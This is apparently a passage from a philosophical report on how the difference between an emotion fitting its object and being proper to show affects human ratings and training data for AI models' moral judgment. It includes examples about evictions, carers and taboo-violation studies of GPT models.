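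An emotion can also be useful without fitting its object. Cohen reports Roberts's distinction between fear that is appropriate because it makes someone avoid a threat and fear that is appropriate because the threat is real. These often go together, but if a customer gets a refund by shouting at a blameless shop assistant, the display of anger is useful even though the anger doesn't fit the assistant.

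Raters can easily merge these standards. Suppose that a rater always judges reactions by whether it would be proper to show them.

| Reaction | Fitting? | Proper to show? | Rater's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger at the eviction, among other tenants | Yes | Yes | "The landlord did wrong" |
| Amusement at the funeral joke | Yes | No | "The joke isn't funny" |
| Delight at an ugly present, in front of the giver | No | Yes | "The present is lovely" |
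| Fury at a waiter because it is raining | No | No | "The waiter did nothing wrong" |

The labels for the anger and the fury are correct because fittingness and propriety agree in those cases, but the labels for the joke and the present are false. Collecting more labels from these raters would only make a model more confident that the joke isn't funny. Raters who give the answer they expect a client to approve of will tend to label by propriety, since propriety is largely a matter of what others approve of.

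Confusing the two standards does little harm if the aim is a polite assistant, since a developer may reasonably want a chatbot not to laugh at the funeral joke. But a model that has learned not to laugh hasn't necessarily learned whether the joke is funny, and it may be unable to explain why another guest had to leave the room.

Moral anger is probably easier to mislabel than amusement, because whether it fits the situation and whether to show it both sound like moral questions. Suppose a man insults the daughter who is caring for him while he is ill. Her anger fits the insult, but many people would think it unkind to show it. A rater who marks the anger as unacceptable may mean that she should be patient with a sick man or that he did nothing wrong, and a model can't distinguish the two from the label.

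*Functional Emotion Without Character* takes its standard for emotions from Aristotle, for whom a good person has the right feelings towards the right objects, at the right times and in the right way. That is a sensible standard for character, but it combines fittingness with propriety. Someone who laughs at a joke during a funeral is laughing at the wrong time, even if the joke is funny. A developer who used this standard to test whether a model can identify what is funny would commit the fallacy that D'Arms and Jacobson describe.

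### Could expression be the better guide?

Feelings can be bad guides to value, although this report has so far treated them as the standard and expressions as more or less faithful copies. Tappolet notes that people in an irritable mood expect others to behave offensively, and that people in a serene mood are less indignant about an offensive remark. People can also have feelings that they reject on reflection, such as shame about having big ears. Suppose a man reading the eviction story feels contempt for the tenant because of her foreign name, recognises this as prejudice, and mentions only the locks and the surgery in his comment. His comment is a better guide to the eviction than a full record of his feelings would be.

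Other philosophers give reasons to think this is common. In Brady's account, an emotion starts with a quick and rather indiscriminate appraisal, which later reflection can correct. Hutton argues that even people with unreliable emotions can gain ethical knowledge from them, but only if they learn to notice signs that an emotion is unfitting. Writing a comment gives people time to reflect and notice those signs. In Kawakami and colleagues' study, people who only imagined a racist remark overestimated how distressed they would be, but strong distress may well have been the more fitting reaction.

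A model trained on what people are willing to say might therefore learn values closer to the ones people hold on reflection, provided that people leave out feelings they have thought about and rejected. But people also leave out feelings that would be dangerous to show. Suppose a live-in carer is furious because her employer pays her late and has taken her passport. Her anger fits the facts, and she stands by it on reflection, but she posts a cheerful photograph because her employer follows her account. Nothing in the photograph or its caption distinguishes her from a carer who has nothing to complain about.

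This kind of suppression affects some people more than others. The people best placed to notice a wrong are often those who suffer it, and many of them depend on the person responsible. The carer's employer, by contrast, can safely complain online about a carer who arrives late. A model trained on posts by carers and their employers would be exposed to more anger about late carers than about late wages.

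People's considered opinions can be wrong too. In *Love and Knowledge* (1989), the philosopher Alison Jaggar discusses "outlaw emotions", which conflict with what those around a person expect her to feel. For example, a woman may feel uneasy about men's sexual banter when she is supposed to be flattered. She may tell herself she is overreacting, because everyone else treats the banter as harmless. If the banter is in fact demeaning, her unease is a better guide than her considered opinion, just as fear was a better guide than judgment for the person on Tappolet's dark street.

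But a feeling isn't fitting just because someone has to hide it. A manager who resents having to promote women may also keep quiet for fear of the consequences. If everyone could write anonymously, the manager's resentment would appear in the data along with the carer's anger. The best way to judge whether each feeling is fitting is to look at the reasons for it. The carer can point to unpaid wages and a missing passport, whereas the manager would have to explain what is wrong with promoting a woman who is good at her job.

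Texts that people write once they are safe are especially valuable for this purpose. A former carer's memoir or court statement may describe both the anger she hid and what her employer did. Such accounts are rarer than cheerful photographs, so counting posts would give them very little weight. A model that learned from the reasons they give could still make good use of them.

### Judging cases that nobody has discussed

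A record of human reactions can't cover everything people will ever do. Suppose a landlord uses an app to switch off the lift for an elderly tenant on the sixth floor after she complains about damp. Nobody has commented on the case, so a model has no reactions to repeat.

Two models might agree on every eviction in the training data and still disagree about the lift. This can happen if one has learned only that people condemn landlords who change locks, while the other has learned that changing the locks was wrong because the landlord used his control over someone's home against a person who could hardly resist. Only the second has learned much that applies to the lift. *Functional Emotion Without Character* makes the same point about AI systems in general. Training a model to win approval can give it good habits, but it can also reward shortcuts, and two systems that interpret a situation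 differently will look identical whenever they give the same answer.

For new cases, the reasons that people give therefore matter more than their sincerity. Stella's pupils can't work out much about whales from one sentence about *Homo erectus*, but they may be able to if she also explains the evidence for evolution, even though she doesn't believe it. Brady calls this kind of grasp understanding, and distinguishes it from knowing that something is so. An insincere comment that explains what was wrong with the eviction could help a model judge the lift case, while a heartfelt "disgusting" could not by itself. So filters that remove short, heated comments may do less harm to a model's moral judgment than to its picture of how people feel.

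Models seem to have learned more than a list of condemned acts, but it isn't clear they have learned the right reasons. *Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?* tested GPT-4o, o1-preview and GPT-5 on acts that break a taboo without harming anyone. The models' judgments resembled people's but were slightly more lenient. How wrong they judged an act to be depended on how much they predicted it would bother someone, not on how harmful they judged it. The paper concludes that the structure of intuitive moral judgment can emerge from language alone.

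This is evidence that a model can learn from text to judge as if it had emotional reactions, but weaker evidence that it has learned about value. If eating a dead pet is disgusting but not wrong, people who condemn it are mistaking their disgust for a sign of a moral wrong, and the models have learned the same mistake. Psychologists have also used scenarios of this kind since the 1990s, so the training data probably contained discussions of them.

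When the researchers let GPT-5 act on requests, it often helped with acts it condemned, though it always refused in a comparison case with openly malicious intent. Döring would expect something similar from anyone who judged without feeling. In one of her examples, an onlooker sees someone harshly punish a toddler for dropping an ice cream, and indignation makes the onlooker step in. But a simpler explanation for GPT-5's behaviour is that its developers train it to be helpful, and helping with a harmless request may be the right thing to do even if most people find the request revolting.

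A better test would use invented cases like the one about the lift and vary the act and the audience separately. Researchers could present the case as a discussion on a tenants' forum, then as one on a landlords' forum, and ask a model each time how wrong the landlord's act was. They could also change the facts, for instance by having a power cut stop the lift. A model that had learned what makes such acts wrong should change its answer when the facts change and keep it when only the forum changes. A model that did the reverse would have learned whom each audience likes to condemn.
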